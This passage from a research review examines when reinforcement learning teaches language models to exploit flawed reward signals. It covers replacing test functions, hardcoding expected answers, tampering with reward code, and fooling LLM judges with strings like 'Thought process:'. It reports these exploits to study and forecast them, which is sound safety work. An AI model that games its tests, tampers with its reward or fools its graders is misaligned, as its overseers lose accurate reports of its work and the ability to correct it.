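The researchers wanted an exploit that the untrained model almost never used but that training would bring out. They removed problems the model already solved in all 16 attempts, and found that the rest had to be hard enough for exploits to appear in a reasonable number of steps. The exploit therefore appeared in three runs out of three under a design they had adjusted to produce exploits. This result is good evidence that ordinary GRPO can lead a model to this exploit, but we can't use it to estimate how often training leads to exploits in coding environments generally.

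They also tried four variations, each in a single run. In one, they told the model that the test function checks the solution and raises an error if any test fails. In another, they told it that writing a function with that name would overwrite the real one. In the other two, they included an editable test function in the code that the model had to complete and return. Exploits appeared within 200 steps in all four.

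The prompt that explained the tests gave the lowest rate, about 21%. With only one run, the drop from 79% could be luck. It could also mean that some exploits start as a misunderstanding about who is supposed to write the tests. The researchers argue against this explanation because the untrained model rarely replaced the test function. That shows confusion was rare at the start, but training reinforces replacing the function whether or not it began as a mistake.

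The two designs with editable tests were harder to interpret. The untrained model already exploited them sometimes. In some answers it left out the test function, which could have been an exploit or an oversight. The researchers added a reward for including the function, so these runs had an extra incentive that the main experiment lacked.

### Easier problems and fewer exploits

A follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the experiment with ten runs of 400 steps. Exploits took over in all ten, though this result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

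The researchers then changed the difficulty of the problems while keeping their number at 992. The model's starting success rate was about 20% on the original set and 49% on an easier set. Exploits took over in every run on the original set, but in only six of ten runs on the easier set. In those six runs, they took over about 70 steps later on average than on the original set. If difficulty made no difference, all four exploit-free runs would land in the easy group only about 4% of the time.

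The way the researchers counted runs may explain part of this. They counted a run as exploiting when exploits outnumbered correct answers, so a model that solved more problems needed more exploits to meet the threshold. When they extended the easy runs to 800 steps, exploit rates on a fixed set of test problems hardly changed, so those runs weren't simply slower to learn to exploit.

GRPO's advantage formula gives a reason to expect the effect. Suppose one of 16 answers to a problem is a successful exploit. If three of the other answers are correct, the exploit's advantage is about 1.7. If eight of the others are correct, it is about 0.85, so training reinforces the exploit about half as strongly.

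Partial credit gave a weaker version of the same result. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues rewarded answers in proportion to the share of tests they passed. The first exploits appeared at about the same time as before. Exploits then took slightly longer to spread because the first 50 had smaller advantages, but the delay wasn't statistically significant, and exploit rates ended up about the same. Competition from honest answers seems to affect how fast an exploit spreads more than it affects when the model first tries it.

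The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, may matter just as much. Deng and colleagues used the same problems and loophole in 305 of their 325 runs, with Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. They defined onset as the step at which half the answers were exploits, and recorded the final step for runs that never reached that level. In one group of ten runs, they cut the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They then repeatedly split the ten runs into two sets of five, and the two sets always had exactly the same median onset. That would be very surprising unless most of the runs had ended without reaching the halfway level.

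### From writing tests to replacing them

Programmers often write tests alongside their code, so a model that has learned from human code may add a test function to an honest solution. In this environment, a correct solution earned full reward whether or not it replaced the test function. Training could therefore reinforce replacing the tests before doing so increased the model's reward.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues supports this explanation. They used perfect labels to remove every successful exploit from the training data, but exploits still took over in four of ten runs. The data still contained failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also replaced the tests. As answers like these became more common, so did the exploit, because replacing the test function can also make a wrong solution pass. A forecast that counts only complete exploits in the starting policy would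 miss this route.

The remaining 20 runs by Deng and colleagues used a different loophole. Their prompt asked for the simplest code that would pass the examples shown in the problem, and a program that passed them earned full reward even if it failed the hidden tests. A model could earn this reward with a faulty program that happened to handle the examples, or by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Among the submissions that passed only the examples, faulty programs were fairly common and clear cases of written-in answers were much rarer, but written-in answers eventually dominated training.

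A likely reason is that a faulty program passes by luck, while hardcoding the answers works on any problem whose examples are visible. An exploit's reliability can therefore matter more than how often the model uses it at first, as long as the model tries it often enough for training to reinforce it. The prompt also asked for the simplest possible code, which pushed the model towards shortcuts, so these runs are weaker evidence about unprompted training than the runs with the replaceable test function.

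### Twenty-six exploits that Qwen seldom learned

EleutherAI also tried to study exploits that emerge during training, but struggled to produce any. The easiest of its 26 kinds of exploit required only a particular piece of text in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the model's program could change the inputs the checker used to compute the expected answers, which let it substitute a case it could solve. The researchers disguised their hints as specifications, logs and error messages, so that a model could in principle work out each exploit.

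They concentrated on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 because these were fairly good at programming and cheap enough to train. They gave the model either one attempt or several with feedback, changed the mix of exploits, and adjusted the training settings. No run within their budget produced a high rate of exploits unless the prompt asked for them.

Each answer received one reward from the flawed checker and another from a secure one. In one run, the gap between the two grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this growth overstated the exploits, because many of the apparent ones were honest programs with bugs, accepted by flawed checkers that ran too few tests.

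The models could exploit flawed checkers when asked. In *Countdown-Code*, where the prompt described a different loophole, Qwen3-8B also learned to exploit it almost every time. EleutherAI suspects, partly from the fine-tuning comparison with GPT-OSS described earlier, that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another. But Qwen3-4B spread one exploit across hundreds of problems and then used it on new ones. Both could be true if Qwen models easily extend a single exploit to new problems but seldom move from one kind of exploit to another.

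The number of exploits also affects how often any one of them earns a reward. If the 750 problems are spread evenly over 26 kinds of exploit, each kind works on about 29 problems. Suppose a model tries one particular exploit in 0.09% of its answers, whatever the problem, and a step has 256 answers:

| Where the exploit works | Rewarded exploits per step | One reward every |
|---|---|---|
| On every problem | 0.23 | 4 steps |
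| On 1 problem in 26 | 0.009 | 113 steps |

On the other problems, the exploit earns no reward unless the solution is also correct, so training tends to make it less likely there. The model could learn to use each exploit only where the hints point to it, but that is harder to learn than replacing the same function every time. This explanation would be stronger if concentrating on a few kinds of exploit had helped. EleutherAI changed the mix of exploits without success but doesn't describe a run with only one kind.

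### Exploits learned by reinforcement learning alone

Another team got a very different result with much larger models. It used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. Some tasks came from existing collections such as SWE-bench, which is built from real software bugs. The team wrote others to allow as many different exploits as possible. No prompt or earlier training document described the exploits to the models, unlike in the related study by Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

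Both models found their first exploits fairly easily and came to exploit their training environments reliably. A single exploit rate would mean little, because the environments allowed different exploits and the team changed the mix during training. GPT-OSS most often altered the tests or read the expected answers and returned them, while Kimi usually wrote the expected answers into its program. Kimi started with a lower propensity to exploit, and in one group of software tasks it never found an exploit.

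The team had designed one environment so that no single trick should work on every task. Many of its tests resisted both overwriting and hard-coded answers, so the team expected the model to find a separate way around each. GPT-OSS instead learned to replace a system program that the tests depended on with one that always reported success. This exploit worked across the environment, so training could reinforce the same behaviour on many tasks. Qwen3-4B had a similarly broad exploit from the start.

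However, the team ordered the tasks to encourage the models to explore, and it changed the mix as exploits saturated some environments. These steps go beyond routine training, and without them exploits might have appeared later or in fewer environments.

The trained models also tried exploits more often in new environments, but unevenly. They often tried one idea and stopped if it failed. Even GPT-OSS, which generalises exploits better than Qwen in EleutherAI's tests, seems to have learned a collection of tricks more than a general habit of looking for flaws.

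### Tests that no correct program can pass

In the experiments described so far, honest solutions could also earn reward. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, removed that possibility by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. Real training sets can also contain broken tasks, as Anthropic found in its own environments.

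The experiment mainly tested whether learning to exploit makes a model misbehave in other settings, so the researchers wanted exploits to appear. The system prompt described two simple ones, with examples: ending the program before the tests ran, and writing the expected answers into the code. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would discover these exploits unaided.

Each condition had five runs, or four if the model was first seeded with documents about exploits. Each run lasted 24 steps, with four problems per step. In the runs where the model learned to exploit, the exploit rate reached about 100% by the end. In some runs the model never learned to, even though the prompt described the exploits and honest work earned no reward. With seeding, the model was exploiting in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps.

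The short runs may explain the failures. Twenty-four steps of four problems each cover only 96 problems, while Qwen3-4B attempted 1,280, including repeats, in its first 80 steps. With wrong tests, a group that contains no exploit also gives GRPO no learning signal, because every answer in it fails. Wrong tests can make an exploit spread very quickly once the model samples it, but they don't make the model more likely to sample it in the first place.

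### Comparing the studies

The table compares the studies by the features that could explain why their results differ.

| Study | Model | What the prompt reveals | Exploit | Can honest work earn reward? | Steps per run | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Name of the test function | One, works on every problem | Yes, about 20% at the start | 200 | 3 | Took over in all 3 |
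| Wong and colleagues, hard problems | Qwen3-4B | Same | Same | Yes, about 20% | 400 | 10 | Took over in all 10 |
| Wong and colleagues, easy problems | Qwen3-4B | Same | Same | Yes, about 49% | 400, then 800 | 10 | Took over in 6 |
| Deng and colleagues, replaceable tests | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | Same | Same | Yes | About 220 on average | 305 | Onset varied with training settings |
| Deng and colleagues, visible examples | Qwen3-0.6B and 4B | Examples, and a request for simple code | Write in the answers to the examples | Yes | Up to 400 | 20 | Written-in answers came to dominate |
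| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Disguised hints | 26 kinds, from trivial to hard | Yes | Not stated | Many variations, number not stated | Very slow, if at all |
| GPT-OSS and Kimi experiment | GPT-OSS 120b, Kimi K2.5 | No description of the exploits | Many kinds, some specific to a task | Yes | Not stated | Number not stated | Reliable in both models |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Full description with examples | Two simple kinds | No | 24 | 5 | About 100% in the runs that learned |

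The model family can't explain the split by itself, because Qwen 3 appears on both sides. A general ability to find exploits can't explain it either, because a model that is poor at finding them can still be very likely to learn a particular easy one. EleutherAI dropped Qwen3-4B from its fine-tuning experiments partly because it failed to find many kinds of exploit, yet the same model learned to replace its tests in every run on the hard problems.

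More information about the loophole doesn't consistently lead to more exploits either. EleutherAI's models received hints, while the model in *Steering RL Training* saw only a function's name. A name may be enough if the model might write the exploit anyway, and an elaborate hint may not help if the model never connects it with the checker. A full description usually makes exploits common, but Jose and Stastny's results show that it doesn't guarantee this in a short run.

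The exploit's breadth is a better candidate explanation. Replacing the test function worked on every problem, while each of the 26 exploits worked on only a few. But the replaceable test function was also simple and close to ordinary programming, so the comparison can't show which of these properties mattered. The GPT-OSS and Kimi experiment had many narrow loopholes and still produced exploits, but it also used far larger models, different tasks and a training order designed to encourage exploration, any of which could have made up for the narrowness.

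Differences in honest success rates could add to the split. Wong and colleagues provide the best evidence that these rates matter, because they changed problem difficulty while keeping the model and loophole the same. EleutherAI used larger Qwen models, which may have solved more of their problems honestly and left exploits with less of an advantage. This is a guess without starting success rates for its runs. The learning rate, the run length and the number of answers per problem also varied or are unknown.

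All the teams in the table wanted to observe exploits, and most adjusted their designs to get them. EleutherAI did the same, failed to get exploits, and published that result. Any teams that failed and didn't publish are missing, so the share of studies with a positive result probably overstates how often a planted loophole leads to exploits.

A useful next experiment would train Qwen3-8B on EleutherAI's problems with a single replaceable test function in place of the 26 flawed checkers. If exploits spread, the model and the problems would no longer plausibly explain the earlier failure, and the design of the exploits would be the most likely cause. If exploits didn't spread, the next step would be to run the same model on the harder LeetCode problems.

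## Exploits that appear only after earlier training

Most of the coding experiments started from a released model and measured the effect of one stage of reinforcement learning. But changes to the model's earlier training can raise an exploit's propensity from practically zero to a level that reinforcement learning can amplify.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Reward tampering is when a model edits the code that computes its own reward. Honest work seldom involves touching that code, so a model is unlikely to stumble on the exploit. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether learning milder exploits would lead a language model to it. They trained a model on four tasks in turn and tested it on a fifth. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt this curriculum with small changes:

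| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Flattery in conversation | Agreeing with the user's views on politics (philosophy in the rebuilt version) |
| Flattery with tools | Giving the user's bad poems at least 3 out of 5 |
| Checklist with an added comment | Reporting that an unfinished checklist is complete |
| Checklist without the comment | The same |
| Reward tampering (test only) | Editing the reward program so that it returns a higher number |

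In the final task, the user asks how many episodes of reinforcement learning have run, and no file contains the answer. The folder contains a short program that returns a fixed reward, and a test that checks whether anyone has changed the program. The model has to edit both to tamper with the reward undetected.

Both teams used expert iteration, which samples many answers, keeps those that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison's trained models tampered in under 1% of trials. Neither retraining them on honest behaviour nor adding harmlessness training eliminated the tampering. The review treats this result as weak evidence about realistic conditions because the curriculum was artificial.

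Training can amplify an exploit that starts at a rate below 1%. Qwen3-4B, for example, learned to replace its tests from a starting rate of 0.09%. Denison and colleagues never rewarded tampering itself, so their result shows how much earlier training can raise the tendency to tamper, but not what would happen if tampering were then rewarded.

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini without any curriculum and saw no tampering in 10,240 attempts, which makes a true rate above about 0.03% unlikely. Denison's team trained a different model, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the curriculum.

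More recently, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on the 80 hackable Anthropic environments described at the start. In simulated tests, the model was then willing to tamper with its reward function. This first stage is closer to routine training than the flattery tasks, though a normal run would mix such environments with many sound ones.

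### Finding an exploit within one conversation

Denison and colleagues suspected that behaviour such as changing the checklist or the reward might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this by giving models several attempts in one conversation. After each failure, the program showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model could use everything it had written so far, but its weights stayed the same.

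On the checklist task without the comment, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 single attempts. With reflection, it cheated in about 2% of 512 conversations, or roughly ten. Even if every conversation had ten attempts, that would be about 5,100 attempts, half as many as in the single-attempt test, so the feedback must have mattered, not just the number of tries. Three stronger models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, cheated in just above 0% of first attempts, but with reflection they cheated in up to 97% of conversations.

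These conditions strongly favoured cheating. No honest answer could earn the reward, and the prompt told the model that it was in training and where to find the code for its environment. Even so, reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to tamper with the reward.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts, with the same limit on output tokens whether or not it could reflect. Without reflection, none of the three runs led to reward tampering, and two stopped after the second task because the model produced fewer than ten successes on the third. With reflection, two of three runs led to a few cases of tampering, even though the final test allowed only single attempts.

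The one run that got further without reflection shows how quickly a model can start finding an exploit. It produced only 19 successes on the checklist task with the comment. After fine-tuning on those 19, the model produced 342 successes on the version without the comment, about one for every 290 tokens of output, including failures. The original model had produced none in 10,240 attempts. The two tasks are nearly identical, so this was a small step, but a forecast based on the original model would have missed the exploit.

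Software agents often run tests, see them fail and try again within a single training attempt. The failures give them some of the feedback that earlier training would provide, so sampling single answers from the starting policy could underestimate how often they would find an exploit.

### Accidental exploits in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* describes an exploit that nobody meant to teach. The model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It works with two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target or the numbers, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewards passing the test, while a separate check, not used in training, records whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

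The researchers first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole, and the others got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were exploits that o4-mini had used without being asked, when it couldn't find a correct answer.

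After fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the loophole. The exploit then emerged within 100 steps of reinforcement learning in several models that had resisted it before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up using it in over 96% of answers. When the researchers removed the exploits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data and repeated the training, its exploit rate stayed near zero, so the few bad examples had caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning in general.

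Seeding didn't work on every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a separate experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% when 5% of the examples were exploits. That is 100 exploits, fewer than in the larger set, so their share of the data may matter more than their number. The smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, which could have left the model worse at solving the puzzles and therefore more likely to exploit them.

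Seeding also changed which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's exploits, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. These are different models, so seeding may not be the only reason, but a seeded run could be a poor predictor of the kind of exploit a model would learn without seeding.

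Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use others. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% of the answers that passed the visible tests before fine-tuning and 38% after both stages. It copied expected answers into its code, which it had not needed to do in the puzzles. Another language model judged which answers cheated, with moderate to substantial agreement with people, so the exact rates are less certain than those for the puzzles.

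### Knowing about an exploit and trying it

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models information about exploits. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, a model with openly published training stages, and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test results. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which made rewards for honest solutions scarcer.

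In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most of the training settings. In another set, the prompts did not mention the exploits, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Reinforcement learning then produced exploits in all four Olmo runs and none of the four GPT-OSS runs.

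The documents had taught the models about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned one of the three in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% before. But without hints they still used the exploits extremely rarely. The GPT-OSS runs show that a model can know about an exploit, have the chance to use it, and still not try it often enough for training to reinforce it. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to use them.

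GPT-OSS 120b did learn exploits without a description in the experiment covered earlier, where the tasks and their order encouraged exploration, so a general inability to do so is an unlikely explanation. The timing of the documents may matter, since Olmo was trained on them before instruction tuning, while GPT-OSS was trained on them after OpenAI had finished its own training. The researchers didn't test whether it does.

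None of these runs shows that models would discover the exploits unaided. The control runs closed the loopholes, so they are useful for studying the effects of cheating but not for measuring how often an uninformed model would find a way to cheat.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

If reinforcement learning can only make existing behaviour more common, earlier training determines which exploits are possible. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for roughly this view of reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will usually fail at k = 1 but probably succeed at k = 256.

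Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the original models' success at high k. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model improved results at every k.

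Several later studies found the same pattern. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested a model from ProRL, a project that argues longer training extends what models can do. With up to 16,384 attempts per question, the trained model solved 48 questions that the original missed, but it missed 175 that the original solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

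In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce each string to a particular letter. On hard problems, applying the rules one at a time took more space than the answer allowed. Before GRPO, the network solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterward, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid step. It first got better at applying single rules, then discovered combinations and reused them.

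The result carried over to Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, after the researchers had first taught the model the individual steps. At the four levels where a step-by-step solution wouldn't fit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting policy rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

The evidence from agents is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested 100 questions that required a second search based on the results of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved five questions that the original model didn't, and failed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its original model did with 16, but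 a rare success can easily fail to appear in 16 attempts.

When reinforcement learning begins may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

### Near-zero propensity under each view

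The two sides disagree less than it seems. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so reinforcement learning can in principle make any answer common. Failing 1,024 times in a row suggests a success rate below about 0.3%, which could still yield hundreds of successes over a long training run. Forecasts depend on whether training can make a very rare behaviour likely enough for the model to find it before the run ends.

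If training mostly shifts probability among complete answers, a model will probably not learn an exploit that it samples once in a billion attempts unless earlier data makes that exploit more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about legitimate solutions to problems that the model never solves. Training could also make the exploit even rarer as it narrows toward answers that already earn reward.

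The propensity of the complete exploit may be misleading if training can combine skills. Suppose an exploit needs two independent steps, each of which appears in one answer in 1,000. Both appear together in one answer in a million, so a run of 76,800 samples has about a 7% chance of containing at least one example. But if each step also helps with honest work, training might raise both to one in 20. The exploit would then appear in one answer in 400, or about 190 times in another run of the same length.

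Forecasters should therefore check whether the parts of an exploit earn reward separately. In programming tasks, reading test files and editing code often earn reward, and they are also most of what reward tampering requires. A meaningless string that fools a judge may have no useful parts for training to build on.

Many exploits are also easy to carry out. A model that can write a sorting program can also write a test that always passes, and this exploit is rare only because the model seldom chooses it. Evidence that training can't teach harder mathematics is weak evidence about whether training can make a model choose the exploit more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised their rates of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

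The training method can also matter. In the letter-rewriting task, the reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an answer with invalid steps could still earn it. Fine-tuning on successful answers produced many more invalid steps than GRPO, which kept them uncommon. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including mistakes, while GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failures on the same problem. The flattery curriculum used a method that imitates successes, so its results may not apply directly to GRPO.

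### When seeding resembles routine training

Seeding is fair evidence about routine training if real training data would contain similar examples, in similar amounts and at a similar stage. The main experiment in *Countdown-Code* meets this standard fairly well for developers who distil from a stronger model and keep any answer that passes the tests. o4-mini produced the exploits in its ordinary attempts at the task, and the researchers simply left them in the data.

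Harder problems could make this kind of accident worse. Suppose the stronger model solves 20% of problems honestly and passes another 1.2% by cheating. Keeping only answers that pass removes the honest failures, so exploits make up 5.7% of the fine-tuning data. The smallest dose in the experiments with 2,000 examples was slightly lower than this, and it was enough to make exploits common in some models.

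Training on the UK institute's documents is further from routine practice because its main runs used nothing else at that stage (about 150 million tokens over two passes). Ordinary pretraining would scatter such text among far more material on other subjects. The Olmo runs therefore show what concentrated knowledge can do, and a few public articles about an exploit might not have the same effect.

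Training on text that only discusses cheating can still affect a model's behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, with no demonstrations (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on what the documents claimed. A developer who searches training data only for working exploits could miss this influence.

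Some researchers now filter reward hacking out of their instruction data. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) removed examples containing the phrase "reward hack" or code associated with known exploits. A keyword filter can miss an exploit written in a different way, and it can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning with some knowledge of an exploit it never saw in fine-tuning, even in an experiment described as unseeded.

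## Flawed LLM judges and hidden keyword rewards

The coding experiments graded answers by running tests. Training on mathematics usually compares the model's answer with a known reference answer, which can be hard to automate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that compare answers using hand-written rules. On mathematics problems, over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. In one such case, the model wrote 45° and the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. The programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, and on general science questions they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

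A language model can act as the judge instead. It reads the reference answer and the model's answer, often with the question, and replies yes or no. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and asked a judge only about the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, versus 55.0% for one trained with rules alone. Developers have a good reason to use judges, but a judge can also accept an answer that contains no mathematics.

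### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this problem while training Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When they then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

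The run covered 120,000 answers, four for each of 30,000 questions, and nobody had seeded the exploit. The exploit was close to honest behaviour, because a worked solution often begins with a phrase like this and the model only had to stop after it.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 67% to 91% of problems, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o accepted a single space on 36% of grade-school arithmetic problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 58% of problems from MATH, a harder collection.

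The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the answer they are supposed to grade. In support of this, hiding the question from the 72B judge cut its average acceptance of the ten strings from 88% to zero on the arithmetic problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On general reasoning questions, however, acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%, so the judge must also be accepting the strings for some other reason there.

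Asking the judge to reason step by step, and taking a majority vote of five judgements, sometimes made the problem worse. Training judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, alongside 160,000 ordinary examples, worked better. These judges accepted the ten strings on at most about 5% of problems, and usually on none.

### A flawed judge that training left alone

A judge's performance on tests like these doesn't show whether a model will exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model acting as judge with a version they had fine-tuned for the job. The fine-tuned judge recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the original, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

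The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each judge. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 steps, while the scores from GPT-4o, which graded the same answers as a check, kept falling. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the reward and GPT-4o's scores stayed close throughout.

Yet the original judge had also failed the static tests, in which the researchers submitted 13 kinds of fake answer:

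| Fake answer | Original judge fooled | Fine-tuned judge fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols such as "{" | 24% | 30% |
| Gibberish | 21% | 11% |
| A claim of authority that the answer is correct | 22% | 35% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge, but the same policy exploited the fine-tuned judge by writing a single symbol, which takes no special strength. A better explanation needs to account for both how often the policy writes each string and how often each judge accepts it.

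### Measuring exposure before training

Lyu and colleagues measured both quantities before training. They took 13 patterns from the tests by Huang and colleagues and added openings such as "Thought process:". They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern by submitting a fixed example of it (or fresh random characters, for gibberish) as the answer to 471 problems. They measured the propensities by sampling each starting policy 4,000 times on problems of the relevant difficulty.

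The original policy almost never wrote any of the patterns, so the researchers seeded them by training three starting policies on 2,000 examples each, mostly the policy's own correct answers. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different share in each starting policy. A pattern that judges often accept was therefore common in one policy and rare in another, which separates the effect of how often a policy writes a pattern from the effect of how often the judge accepts it.

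The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three were unseeded controls. The researchers tested the policy every ten steps and counted a pattern as exploited once its successful uses had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

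A later pair of runs gives a simple example of exposure. The researchers seeded only two patterns, at 3% of the examples in total. One was a false claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The other claimed that a theorem proved the answer correct, without doing any work. In one run, the starting policy wrote the first in 2.13% of samples and the second in 0.59%. The judge accepted the first on 61% of problems and the second on 90%. With 256 samples per step, the expected numbers of rewarded exploits per step were:

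- false claim of analysis: 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 ≈ 3.3
- unsupported theorem: 0.0059 × 0.90 × 256 ≈ 1.4

The second pattern fooled the judge more easily, but the policy would initially collect more than twice as many rewards from the first. During training, the policy exploited the first pattern, starting at step 60.

### Which exploit came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard problems. In each of these 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had the highest product of acceptance rate and propensity, though it was not the highest on either measure alone.

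The researchers also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In six, they seeded two patterns, as in the example above, choosing pairs for which exposure disagreed with either the judge's acceptance rate or the propensity. In the other four, they repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one pattern, to simulate a developer patching that loophole.

| Runs | Correctly named by exposure | By judge's acceptance rate | By propensity |
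|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two patterns seeded | 6 of 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 | 2 |

Only the top row fairly shows how well the simpler measures do, because the other runs were chosen to make those measures fail. The two-pattern policies were trained only if the prediction was stable and the exposure high, so the perfect score for those six runs applies to such clear cases. The 12 main runs are also not fully independent, since they share three starting policies.

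Exposure also helped predict the timing. In the main runs, the first onset came at roughly step 280 divided by the number of rewarded exploits expected per step. For the example with 3.3 per step, the exact formula gave step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. All nine onsets of patterns that exposure had correctly predicted fell within their ranges. The policies usually collected more than 280 rewards before an onset (234 to 804), because the rate of collection rises as training reinforces the pattern.

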